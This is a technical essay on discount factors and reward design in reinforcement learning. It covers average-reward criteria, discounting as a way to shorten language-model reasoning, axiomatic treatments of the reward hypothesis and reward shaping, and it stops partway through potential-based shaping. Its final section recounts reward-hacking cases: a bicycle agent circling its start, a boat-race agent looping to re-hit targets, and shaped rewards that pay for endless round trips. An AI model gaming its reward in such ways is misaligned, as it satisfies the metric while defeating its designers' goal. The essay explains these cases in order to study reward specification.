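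A small case shows the difficulty. Two states, X and Y, alternate forever whatever the agent does. Action a gives a reward of 20 in X and 0 in Y, and action b gives 0 in X and 19 in Y. The agent can't tell the states apart and has to use the same action in both. At γ = 0.9:

| Policy | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a | 105.3 | 94.7 | 10 |
| always b | 90.0 | 100.0 | 9.5 |

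An agent that could distinguish the states would take a in X and b in Y, and no policy would do better from either state. If the agent can't distinguish them, "always a" is better from X and "always b" is better from Y, so neither policy ranks first under the discounted criterion.

We could fix this by averaging the utilities over states, but we would have to choose the weights. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by how likely the agent is to start there. They object that a long-lived agent may never return to its starting states, so this gives its first moments too much importance. If we instead weight each state by how much time the agent spends in it, the ranking of policies no longer depends on γ. In the example, the agent spends half its time in each state, so "always a" scores (105.3 + 94.7)/2 = 100 and "always b" scores 95. Multiplying the scores by 1 − γ gives the average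 rewards, 10 and 9.5, whatever γ is. This is because the expected reward is the same on every step once the agent's state has its long-run distribution, so discounting only multiplies it by a constant.

Ordinary discounted methods do not maximize average reward for every value of γ. Q-learning and SARSA pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, and that choice depends on γ. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with an endless task in which the agent repeatedly chooses between +1 immediately and +2 after five steps. The agent chooses the +1 when γ is low and the +2 when it is high.

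Raising γ above the critical threshold would solve this in principle, but Naik and colleagues argue that most methods become unstable as γ approaches 1, and that the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which a learning agent doesn't know in advance. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) takes up the argument and adds that over long horizons the gaps between the values of actions can become too small for an approximation to detect. For example, wasting one step on the way to G lowers G's utility by 1 unit at any γ. This is 10% of G's utility at γ = 0.9 but only 1% at γ = 0.99, so a network whose estimates are off by a few percent would miss it.

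The argument covers only continuing tasks, as Naik and colleagues say, so the paper's title is broader than its argument. When a task has a real starting point and a real chance of ending at each step, the expected total reward from the start is a single number, equal to the discounted utility of the start state. That objective is not artificial, even if the agent uses a neural network. Naik and colleagues also allow that other fixed weights on states might be useful in some applications, though they regard this as an extension of the usual framework. It seems to me a smaller step than they suggest, since the designer already has to choose the rewards.

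Grand-Clément and Petrik's limit partly addresses the complaint that nobody can know the critical threshold. It works when the model is known and the policy can choose any action in any state. It doesn't help an agent that is still learning the transitions, or one like the agent that confuses X and Y.

Average reward also has problems. Suppose the agent in G can take an action that leads to the end state, and its policy takes that action with probability ε. The average reward is 1 if ε = 0 but drops to 0 for any positive ε, even one in a billion. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that such jumps can make it inefficient to improve a policy by small adjustments. The averaged version of the Bellman equation also lacks the contraction property and may have several solutions.

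I think Naik and colleagues are right to criticize the common practice of choosing γ for convenience in a never-ending task and then treating the resulting policy as the best one for that task. Their argument is much weaker when γ represents something real, such as an interest rate or a risk of failure.

### Language models and the length of an answer

An answer from a language model has a maximum length, so its return is finite without discounting. Yang and colleagues found in a 2026 survey that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. If the only reward is a score at the end, a γ below 1 makes long answers worth less. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer of 200 tokens would be worth about 0.82 at its first token, and a correct answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.37. They describe this as a possible but largely unexplored way to control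 length.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, did try it. Models that reason at length before answering use a lot of computation, and the question was whether discounting could shorten the reasoning without making the answers worse. The reward is the usual 1 or 0 for the final answer. Let p be the probability that the model answers correctly, and L the average length of its correct answers. A correct answer that ends at step n has a return of γ^(n−1), which is close to 1 − (1 − γ)(n − 1) when γ is close to 1. Averaging over answers gives

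```
expected return ≈ p × [ 1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1) ]
```

with an error of at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)(1 − γ)², where H is the maximum length. As γ approaches 1, the term with L shrinks and p decides which policy is best. Length matters only between policies with the same p. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy maximizes the probability of success first and then, among the policies that do so, has the shortest successful answers. They also show that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists when the model can represent only a limited, finite set of policies.

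The discount factor γ may have to be very close to 1 for a more accurate policy to have a higher return than one with shorter answers. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time with answers of 201 tokens, and another is right 89% of the time with answers of 101 tokens. The more accurate policy has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.99989. At γ = 0.999, the policy with shorter answers has the higher return, 0.81 to 0.74. The threshold differs from question to question, and tends to be closer to 1 when the policies are nearly equal in accuracy. For a finite set of questions, some γ below 1 is high enough for all of them.

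Ayoub and colleagues say there is no tradeoff between accuracy and length up to a certain point, but the theorem supports this only for length that contributes nothing to accuracy. If the most accurate policy available needs long answers, a γ above the threshold will leave them long.

#### How the training worked

The models learned with GRPO. Each answer's reward was

```
γ^K × (correctness) + (formatting reward)
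```

where K is the number of tokens in the reasoning, which the model writes between special tags. Tokens outside the tags, including the final answer, didn't count towards K, and the formatting reward had no discount. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed, or shortened the answer itself, for instance by dropping zeros from a long number.

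They also added a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model, which they updated periodically. Without some constraint like this, the model can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. They adjusted the number of sampled answers where necessary so that both methods trained on similar amounts of data, since shorter answers provide fewer tokens to learn from.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's scores may be part of why a brake is needed. At γ = 0.9999, two correct answers with 100 and 200 reasoning tokens score about 0.99 and 0.98. If they form a group, the division turns their scores into +1 and −1, the same as for a right and a wrong answer. So when every answer in a group is correct, the pressure to be brief doesn't fade as γ approaches 1, although it does in the theorem's expected return.

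#### What happened to accuracy and length

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with and without discounting. Accuracy here is the percentage of problems that a model gets right with a single answer:

| Test | Model | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06 | 91.07 | 217.60 | 170.08 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125.43 | 108.67 |
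| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491.32 | 384.96 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328.43 | 257.73 |
| AMC 2023 | Phi-4 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1134.30 | 716.29 |
| AIME 2025 | Phi-4 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1263.87 | 800.09 |
| Minerva | Phi-4 | 28.46 | 29.85 | 553.74 | 318.10 |
| Olympiad | Phi-4 | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1059.92 | 707.64 |
| AMC 2023 | Qwen2.5 14B | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737.47 | 582.31 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5 14B | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891.43 | 699.56 |
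| Minerva | Qwen2.5 14B | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522.14 | 437.31 |
| Olympiad | Qwen2.5 14B | 35.13 | 34.76 | 797.57 | 684.02 |

Answers became shorter in all twelve comparisons, by 13% to 43%. Accuracy fell in three of them, by 1.24 points at most. The first four rows are the most reliable, since they average over three training runs and ten evaluation runs each. I wouldn't read much into the large accuracy gains in the lower rows. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's rise from 14.00 to 19.33 means fewer than two more problems solved.

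The equal accuracies also result partly from how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They tried several values, kept those whose training accuracy matched or exceeded that of the undiscounted run, and reported the one with the shortest answers. The table still shows that such values exist and that the match mostly carries over to the test problems, but it doesn't show that every γ slightly below 1 preserves accuracy. In a separate series on GSM8K with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounting kept shortening the answers, and accuracy eventually dropped.

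### A small penalty per step

A designer can get much the same effect with γ = 1 and a small negative reward for each token. The link is an identity for a reward of 1 that arrives n steps from now:

```
γⁿ = 1 − (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)
```

A reward of 1 delayed by n steps is worth the same as an immediate reward of 1 minus a penalty of (1 − γ) for each step of waiting, with later penalties discounted. When γ is close to 1, the penalties are nearly equal and add up to about n(1 − γ). A discount factor of 0.9999 therefore acts much like a penalty of 0.0001 per token. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that several existing methods with length penalties should also put accuracy first and length second, if the penalty is small enough.

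Discounting is similar to a per-token penalty, except that a wrong answer has a return of 0 under discounting regardless of its length. A per-token penalty lowers the return as a wrong answer gets longer, so unlike discounting alone, it gives the model a reason to give up quickly on a problem it can't solve.

Discounting and a per-step penalty also affect the agent differently when the final reward is negative. In Russell and Norvig's grid, a large enough penalty per step made the agent head for the −1 exit. Discounting with no penalty gives the agent a reason to delay that exit, because a −1 counts for less the later it comes.

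### When a task needs its steps

The mathematics answers evidently contained some unnecessary reasoning, but an agent that has to operate several pieces of software in turn may have less to cut. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps in which a task might be to move one alarm and switch off the others. Their method gives each turn (one round of action and response) credit for the rewards that follow it, including a final reward for completing the task. It uses γ = 1, but they also tested γ = 0.95.

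The effect of discounting has been called a "length tax". If the agent inserts a turn that changes nothing, every later reward arrives one turn later, and the credit that earlier turns get from those rewards falls by a fraction 1 − γ. At γ = 0.95, this is 5% per extra turn, whether the turn was idle or a necessary check of the alarm list. At the same γ, the first turn of a 34-turn task gets about 18% of the final reward as credit.

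| Model size | Tasks completed, γ = 1 | Tasks completed, γ = 0.95 | GRPO, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 71.53% | 68.48% | 66.32% |
| 9B | 78.15% | 68.20% | 72.79% |
| 35B | 78.65% | 65.13% | 75.00% |

With discounting, the two larger models did worse than under plain GRPO. At 9B, the average number of turns on hard tasks fell from 31.2 to 24.1, and the success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%. Ma and colleagues say that performance on easy tasks hardly declined, which fits the 4B model (93.3% to 92.6%) better than the 9B model (95.2% to 88.6%).

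Another experiment applied discounting only to groups where every attempt had succeeded, so that it only ranked successful attempts by length. The 4B model did about as well as without discounting, but the 9B model fell to 73.64% and the 35B model to 74.31%. Presumably the models learned to finish sooner and did so even on tasks that needed the extra turns.

Each of these averages comes from three training runs, and the discounted runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points at 35B. The direction is the same at all three sizes, though, and is consistent with the mathematics that explains the shorter answers in Ayoub and colleagues' work. Ayoub and colleagues searched for a γ that preserved training accuracy, whereas the AppWorld experiment used 0.95, the default of an earlier method. That value gives an effective horizon of 20 turns, while hard tasks took more than 30. Ma and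 colleagues cite two earlier works that describe any γ below 1 as incompatible with this kind of training, but in their own comparison they don't test a value such as 0.999, at which an extra turn would reduce later credit by 0.1% instead of 5%.

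## Which preferences can be written as rewards

In 2004, Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal someone has for an agent can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of some reward. Lowering the discount factor γ from 1 to 0.95 changes what the agent prefers, as changing a reward does.

Testing the claim requires describing goals without referring to rewards. One option is to rank histories, where a history is the sequence of states and actions from the first step to the last.

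### Utility over histories

Suppose someone can compare any two histories, and also any two lotteries over histories, such as an even chance of one history or another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put four conditions on such comparisons:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
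- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a coin toss between A and C is at least as good as the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

They proved that the four conditions hold if and only if there is a number u(h) for each history h such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. These numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The function u is the utility over histories. Unlike the utility of a state, it does not depend on a policy.

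Any utility over histories yields a reward function. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let each step's reward be the amount by which it raises u:

```
reward for step x after history h = u(h followed by x) − u(h)
```

The rewards along a history then add up to its utility, because the intermediate terms cancel. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that with such rewards the hypothesis holds for every ranking that meets the four conditions.

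Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has described reward functions and utility functions as partially equivalent. One can always convert rewards into a utility over histories by adding them up. One can also convert a utility over histories into rewards, but the reward for a step may then depend on everything that came before it, whereas an MDP's reward function depends only on the current step. A utility may also depend on facts the agent never observes, such as whether a patient recovered after leaving the clinic, in which case someone who does observe them has to supply the reward.

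The interesting question is therefore which rankings need no memory.

### When the past can be ignored

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) add a condition called memorylessness to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If two histories begin with the same steps, removing those steps doesn't change which one is preferred. The condition fails for someone whose choice of dinner depends on what they had for lunch.

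With memorylessness, the utility takes the form

```
u(x·h) = r(x) + m(x) u(h)
```

where x is the first step, h is what follows it, and m(x) is a positive multiplier. The proof is short. For a fixed x, the person ranks lotteries over futures in the same order whether or not x comes first. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two utilities that give the same order can differ only in their zero and their unit. The shift in the zero is r(x), and the change of unit is m(x). Each step therefore needs two numbers, and no history needs a number of its own.

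Over three steps, the formula gives r(x₁) + m(x₁) r(x₂) + m(x₁) m(x₂) r(x₃). This is a discounted return in which each step has its own discount factor.

### From a multiplier to a single γ

A single γ requires a further condition. Take two first steps, x and y, and two futures, A and B, that can follow either of them. One lottery gives x then A or y then B, with even chances. The other gives x then B or y then A. Their expected utilities differ by

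```
½ [m(x) − m(y)] [u(A) − u(B)]
```

Someone who never cares about the pairing must therefore use the same multiplier for x and y. If this holds for all steps, the multiplier is a constant, γ.

In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived a discounted sum from axioms for streams of consumption without chance outcomes. Under his stationarity condition, which resembles memorylessness, changing a first period that two streams share doesn't alter their ranking. Getting a plain sum with one discount factor also requires assuming that consumption in one period doesn't affect the value of consumption in another. Pitis (2019) objects in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that such assumptions don't necessarily suit sequential decisions in general.

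Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a different condition, additivity, which fixes the multiplier at 1. Additivity lets one replace the opening steps of both histories, even inside a larger lottery, with any others that lead to the same state, or remove them, without changing the preference. Removing the opening steps has a multiplier of 1, so every step must have a multiplier of 1 too. A γ below 1 can then represent only a chance that the process ends.

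A still stronger condition is that the utility of a history depends only on its start and end states, as in chess but not in gymnastics. The utility is then φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of the state, and the reward for each step is the increase in φ.

### Three verdicts on the reward hypothesis

| | What the person ranks | Conditions added to the first four | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
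| Pitis | pairs of a starting state and a policy | Markov preference, irrelevance of unrealizable actions, dynamic consistency, horizon continuity | positive, sometimes above 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | finite histories | memorylessness | positive, sometimes above 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | finite histories | additivity | 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues | finite histories | temporal γ-indifference | from 0 to 1 |

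Pitis ranks policies instead of histories because a history leaves out what might have happened. An agent that gambled and got lucky has the same history as one that was never in danger. The first added condition, Markov preference, means that the ranking doesn't depend on the time or on earlier events. The second is that two policies are equally good if they produce the same process from the starting state. Dynamic consistency means that the ranking of plans just before an action agrees with the ranking just after it. Horizon continuity means that as n grows, following a policy for n steps and then switching gets closer to following it forever.

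Temporal γ-indifference requires that putting step x in front of both future A and future B multiplies the strength of a person's preference between them by γ(x). This condition can be stated with lotteries, without utilities. When γ(x) = 1, for example, the person is indifferent between an even chance of "x then A" or B and an even chance of "x then B" or A. Bowling and colleagues show that the condition is essentially memorylessness with the multiplier capped at 1. It also allows a multiplier of 0, which ends an episode because nothing afterwards counts.

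Researchers disagree about whether to cap the multiplier at 1. The usual argument for a cap is that each repetition of a step with a multiplier of 2 would double the utility of whatever follows, without limit. Pitis answers that many steps can't be repeated forever. A chess player can't keep making the same opening move, for example, so nobody needs a preference about doing so. On this view, a multiplier can exceed 1 on some steps as long as the multipliers together shrink the weight on future utility in the long run.

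On the hypothesis, Pitis concludes that an MDP with a fixed γ can't represent every rational preference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that summed reward is enough only under additivity, and that memoryless preferences may also need the multiplier. Bowling and colleagues prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when all five conditions do, without affirming or rejecting it.

These conclusions are closer than they look, because Bowling and colleagues count a step-dependent discount as part of "the cumulative sum", while Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh count it as something extra. A designer could multiply the discounts into the rewards so that the agent receives a single number per step, but that number would then depend on the earlier steps.

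### What a fixed γ can still match

A table of state utilities can never refute the reward hypothesis, because some rewards match any such table. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives them:

```
r(s) = U(s) − γ × max over a of (sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) U(s′))
```

In the running example with γ = 0.9, utilities of 2 for L, 3 for R and 7 for G require rewards of 2 for L, 3 − 6.3 = −3.3 for R and 7 − 6.3 = 0.7 for G. Rewards can be found in the same way for any other three utilities.

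Pitis applies the same rearrangement to the value of each action under the best policy. For any preferences that satisfy the seven axioms and any γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives every state and action its correct value under the best policy. An agent that acts optimally under these rewards therefore does what the person wants, even if the person's own multipliers vary from step to step.

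The trouble is with agents that make mistakes. Suppose an agent first chooses a safe or an ambitious project and then works carefully, for a reward of 10, or carelessly, for 0. The safe project gives 8 at once and has a multiplier of 0.1, so later work hardly matters. The ambitious one gives nothing at once and has a multiplier of 1. With γ = 0.5, the matching rewards for the first choice are 9 − 5 = 4 and 10 − 5 = 5:

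| Plan | Person's utility | Return with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ambitious, careful | 10 | 10 |
| safe, careful | 9 | 9 |
| safe, careless | 8 | 4 |
| ambitious, careless | 0 | 5 |

These rewards give the careful plans the right values but put the careless ones in the wrong order. An agent that can't avoid being careless should choose the safe project, but these rewards lead it to choose the ambitious one. Changing γ doesn't correct the order, since the ambitious project's matching reward is 1 higher at every γ.

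Pitis gives an example in which no fixed γ can fit the utilities if the model has one state per path. An agent walks forever along a high, middle or low path on a cliff, and can jump down but not climb back. Rewards that fit the utilities of five of its seven plans put the other two in the wrong order.

### A preference that no reward expresses

An author writes two chapters and chooses British or American spelling in each. The publisher accepts either spelling but wants the same one in both. The state is the current chapter, and the choice of spelling doesn't affect which chapter comes next. A reward function therefore consists of four numbers: B₁ and A₁ for British and American spelling in the first chapter, and B₂ and A₂ for the second, with any discounting already included.

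```
consistent books:   B₁ + B₂   and   A₁ + A₂
mixed books:        B₁ + A₂   and   A₁ + B₂
```

The returns of the two consistent books add up to B₁ + B₂ + A₁ + A₂, and so do those of the two mixed books. If each consistent book had a higher return than each mixed one, the first total would be larger, so no reward function expresses the publisher's preference at any γ. For instance, a reward of 1 for British spelling gives the all-British book a return of 2, the mixed books 1 and the all-American book 0.

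The preference breaks memorylessness because the better spelling for the second chapter depends on the spelling in the first. A multiplier for each step doesn't help either, because any positive multiplier for the first chapter leaves the order of B₂ and A₂ unchanged.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the reverse of this example, in which the agent should act differently in the two states. The equal totals rule out a reward function for this task too. Abel and colleagues consider three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that may leave some pairs unranked, and a similar ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each, they prove that some tasks cannot be expressed with a reward function. One such task in a grid is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

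Rewards can always express a single deterministic policy. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, one can give +1 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other. Difficulties arise when several policies are acceptable. Suppose the publisher accepts every book except the all-American one. A reward of 1 for each British chapter ranks the three acceptable books above the fourth, with returns of 2, 1 and 1 against 0. But no rewards can make those three equal and still better than the fourth, because equality would require B₁ = A₁ and B₂ = A₂, which would give the fourth book the same return.

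Some tasks are also inexpressible because they depend on what the agent would do in states it never reaches. If two policies differ only in such a state, they have the same return under every reward function. Bowling and colleagues rule these tasks out by assumption, because the two policies produce identical histories. This seems right for goals about outcomes. But a goal about what a robot would do in an emergency that never happens is not about outcomes, and no reward for what actually happens can express it.

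#### Checking a task by computer

A computer can check whether a given task has a reward function. Expected returns are visit counts times rewards, as in the successor representation, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. Abel and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time in the size of the problem. For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. If the rewards must come from a fixed finite list, such as 0 and 1, the corresponding problem for rankings of policies is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

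They also tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could not express some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble goals people have, so these shares don't estimate how often rewards fail to express real goals.

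Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore have no correct reward function to choose.

### Remembering more

Including the first chapter's spelling in the second chapter's state solves the publisher's problem. The designer can then give a reward of 1 if the spellings match and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues cite later work in which Abel and others solve examples of this type by constructing a larger state.

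In principle, the states can always be redefined so that preferences depend only on the present one. Pitis describes a general construction that treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same original state and the person ranks all future policies identically after both. But the new set of states may be infinite, even uncountable, when the original is finite. The publisher's rule requires remembering one choice, however many chapters there are, while a rule against using any word more than ten times would require a count for every word.

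The reply preserves the reward hypothesis but weakens it. With unlimited memory in the state, the hypothesis requires only the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. But the agent has to learn a utility for each added state. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards for whole histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows quickly with their length.

### Using several rewards

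The other reply leaves the state alone and uses more than one reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a policy acceptable if its expected return under each reward reaches some minimum. For the publisher, the first reward can be +1 for American spelling in the first chapter and −1 for American spelling in the second. The second reward is the same with the signs reversed. Both returns must be at least −0.5:

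| First chapter | Second chapter | First return | Second return | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | British | 0 | 0 | yes |
| American | American | 0 | 0 | yes |
| American | British | +1 | −1 | no |
| British | American | −1 | +1 | no |

Miura proves that such rewards exist for any set of deterministic policies, unless an acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. The number of rewards needed is at most the number of unacceptable policies.

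The guarantee doesn't extend to policies that choose at random. An author who tosses a separate coin for each chapter has an expected return of 0 under both rewards, so the policy meets the minimum returns, but half of the resulting books have mixed spelling. Minimum returns constrain only averages, and this author's average visits are the same as those of an author who tosses one coin for the whole book.

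Limits on averages also conflict with the independence condition. Suppose a company maximizes profit subject to an expected safety score of at least 0:

| Plan | Profit | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| A or C, by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B or C, by coin toss | 1.5 | 0 |

The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But it prefers a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C, and together these preferences violate independence. If the coin lands on B, the company then wants to switch to A. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and consider this change of mind harder to defend than the violation of independence. How strong this objection is depends on the limit, though. A regulator who caps a fleet's average emissions intends clean cars to make up for dirty ones and has no reason to object to any single car.

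### Preference reversal

Someone may prefer 10 now to 15 one step later, and yet prefer 15 after six steps to 10 after five. Hyperbolic discounting produces this pattern. With a weight of 1/(1 + t) for a reward after t steps:

| Choice | Worth of the 10 | Worth of the 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 now, or 15 after one step | 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |
| 10 after five steps, or 15 after six | 10/6 = 1.67 | 15/7 = 2.14 |

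No single discount factor γ can represent a preference for 10 now over 15 one step later together with a preference for 15 after six steps over 10 after five. Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so the 15 is preferred at every delay if γ is above 2/3 and at none if γ is below it. Hyperbolic discounting can represent both preferences because the first step of delay halves the weight, while the sixth multiplies it by 6/7.

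The person who plans at step 0 to wait for the 15 will take the 10 at step 5 if the weights start again from 1 at that point. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. The ranking made at step 0 satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so it isn't at fault, but it breaks memorylessness, since putting five empty steps in front of both options changes which is better. If the state includes a clock, the designer can divide each reward by 1 + t and set γ = 1, and the agent will keep to the plan and take the 15. No such adjustment to the rewards can represent a person who restarts the weights at every step, because that person's ranking changes each time.

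The weight 1/(1 + t) is also the average of γᵗ when every γ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so it suits an agent that doesn't know its chance of surviving each step. After surviving five steps, the agent has evidence that this chance is high, and the correct weight for the next step is 6/7 rather than 1/2. The 15 is then worth about 12.9 against 10, so the agent has no reason to change its mind and waits as planned.

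### General discounting combined with risk

Attitudes to risk can require memory in the same way. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. It maximizes the mean of its total reward minus a penalty times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty exceeds 2, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

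Bowling and colleagues attribute this case to temporal γ-indifference and note that a larger state solves it. That fix does produce the right policy here, but a penalty on variance also violates the independence axiom. With a penalty above 2, the agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, and a certain 0 to an even chance of 1 or 0. No reward function can reproduce that ranking, however much the state includes.

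Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, developed methods for agents that combine any non-increasing discount weights with a range of attitudes to risk. Their introductory example is a grid with six possible targets, each of which offers a certain payoff or two equally likely ones:

| Target | Payoffs | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 or 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 70 or 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 40 or 10 | 5 |
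| 4 | 20 for certain | 7 |
| 5 | 70 or 20 | 9 |
| 6 | 40 or 30 | 11 |

The measure of risk is −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)], where G is the discounted payoff and a larger β means more caution. Under this measure, an even chance of nothing is never worth more than log(2)/β, or 1.39 at β = 0.5, however large the prize. The best target depends on both the discounting and the caution:

| Attitude to risk | Weights 0.8ᵗ | Weights 1/(1 + t) |
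|---|---|---|
| neutral | 2 | 1 |
| β = 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| β = 1.5 | 4 | 6 |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the neutral agent choose an earlier target and both cautious agents a later one. Compared with 0.8ᵗ, the hyperbolic weights fall faster over the first few steps and more slowly after that. The neutral agent therefore takes the nearest gamble. The cautious agents see little value in the early gambles, so they wait, and after the first few steps they lose less by waiting a few more.

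Moghimi and colleagues find the best policy by adding a clock and a running total of past rewards to the state, then working backward from a known final step. For the risk measure in the grid, this enlarged problem is an ordinary reward problem, because maximizing the measure is the same as maximizing the expected value of −exp(−βG), which the designer can give as a single reward at the end.

In 2019, Fedus and colleagues approximated hyperbolic discounting by learning utilities for many values of γ at once, but their policy did not depend on time. Moghimi and colleagues later reported that a policy that does depend on time performs better in a small test environment and on Atari games. For tasks without a final step, they use general discounting and risk aversion up to a chosen horizon, then switch to a risk-neutral policy with a single γ. They prove a bound on the loss from this approximation.

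## What happens when designers reward progress instead of the goal

A designer can easily express the goal of reaching some place with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else. But an agent may learn almost nothing from such rewards, because they are all 0 until it first arrives. If the place is at the far end of a corridor of n squares and the agent starts out by stepping back and forth at random, it needs about n² steps on average to get there, which is 100 steps for 10 squares and 10,000 for 100.

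Designers often add rewards for signs of progress, such as getting closer to the goal or completing a stage. This is called reward shaping. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox counts 13 of 19 papers on autonomous driving that do this, for instance by rewarding the agent for staying near the middle of the lane or keeping further away from other vehicles.

A designer who rewards progress is usually right that the rewarded states are promising, because states near a goal tend to have high utility. But the agent adds up its rewards over time, so it receives the reward again every time it returns to one of those states.

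### Steps that pay for ever

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it headed the other way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected rewards on one half of each circle and received no punishment on the other.

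In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal after the fourth. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100 and ends the task. The direct route from position 1 has a return of −3 + 100 = 97. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move except the last. The return of the direct route rises to 106, but moving forward and back again now gives 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, making another round trip is therefore always better than finishing immediately.

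Discounting can hide the mistake. With these numbers, an agent with γ = 0.99 still goes to the goal, because endless round trips are worth only about half as much. Above about 0.995, it makes round trips forever, so an engineer who raised γ past that point to make the agent more farsighted would find that the bicycle no longer reached the goal.

The best-known later case is a simulated boat race that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described in 2016. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, recount it. The designers wanted the agent to complete laps as fast as possible and rewarded it for hitting targets along the way. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets again and again without completing the lap. (They also have the bicycle circling its goal, but the passage that Klassen quotes from the original paper puts the circles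 around the starting point.)

Both agents had learned successfully, since circling earned more reward than finishing. A better learning algorithm would probably have led them to circle sooner.

The sign of the rewards makes a large difference. Knox compares three reward functions for an agent that should reach a goal in a grid as quickly as possible:

| Towards the goal | Any other move | What the return counts |
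|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | moves towards the goal, so the agent gains by never arriving |
| 0 | −1 | moves in a wrong direction |
| −1 | −1 | time taken to reach the goal |

The reward in the middle row removes the reason to loop, but Knox still calls it misaligned. If the goal moves, or if the designer was wrong about which moves lead there, the agent will follow the designer's mistaken route. The reward in the last row doesn't specify a route, so it stays correct in any layout.

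Progress rewards can also do harm when the agent doesn't collect them repeatedly. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine published reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher return. In Knox's simplified version, the car earns 1 for each of the four stretches of road it completes before crashing and loses 1 for the crash, so its return is 3, compared with 0 for the parked car.

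### Paying for the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that can't change the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which may be any guess about how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns, in addition to its normal reward,

```
F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

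Moving to a state with a higher potential usually pays, and moving back costs about as much. Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up as follows:

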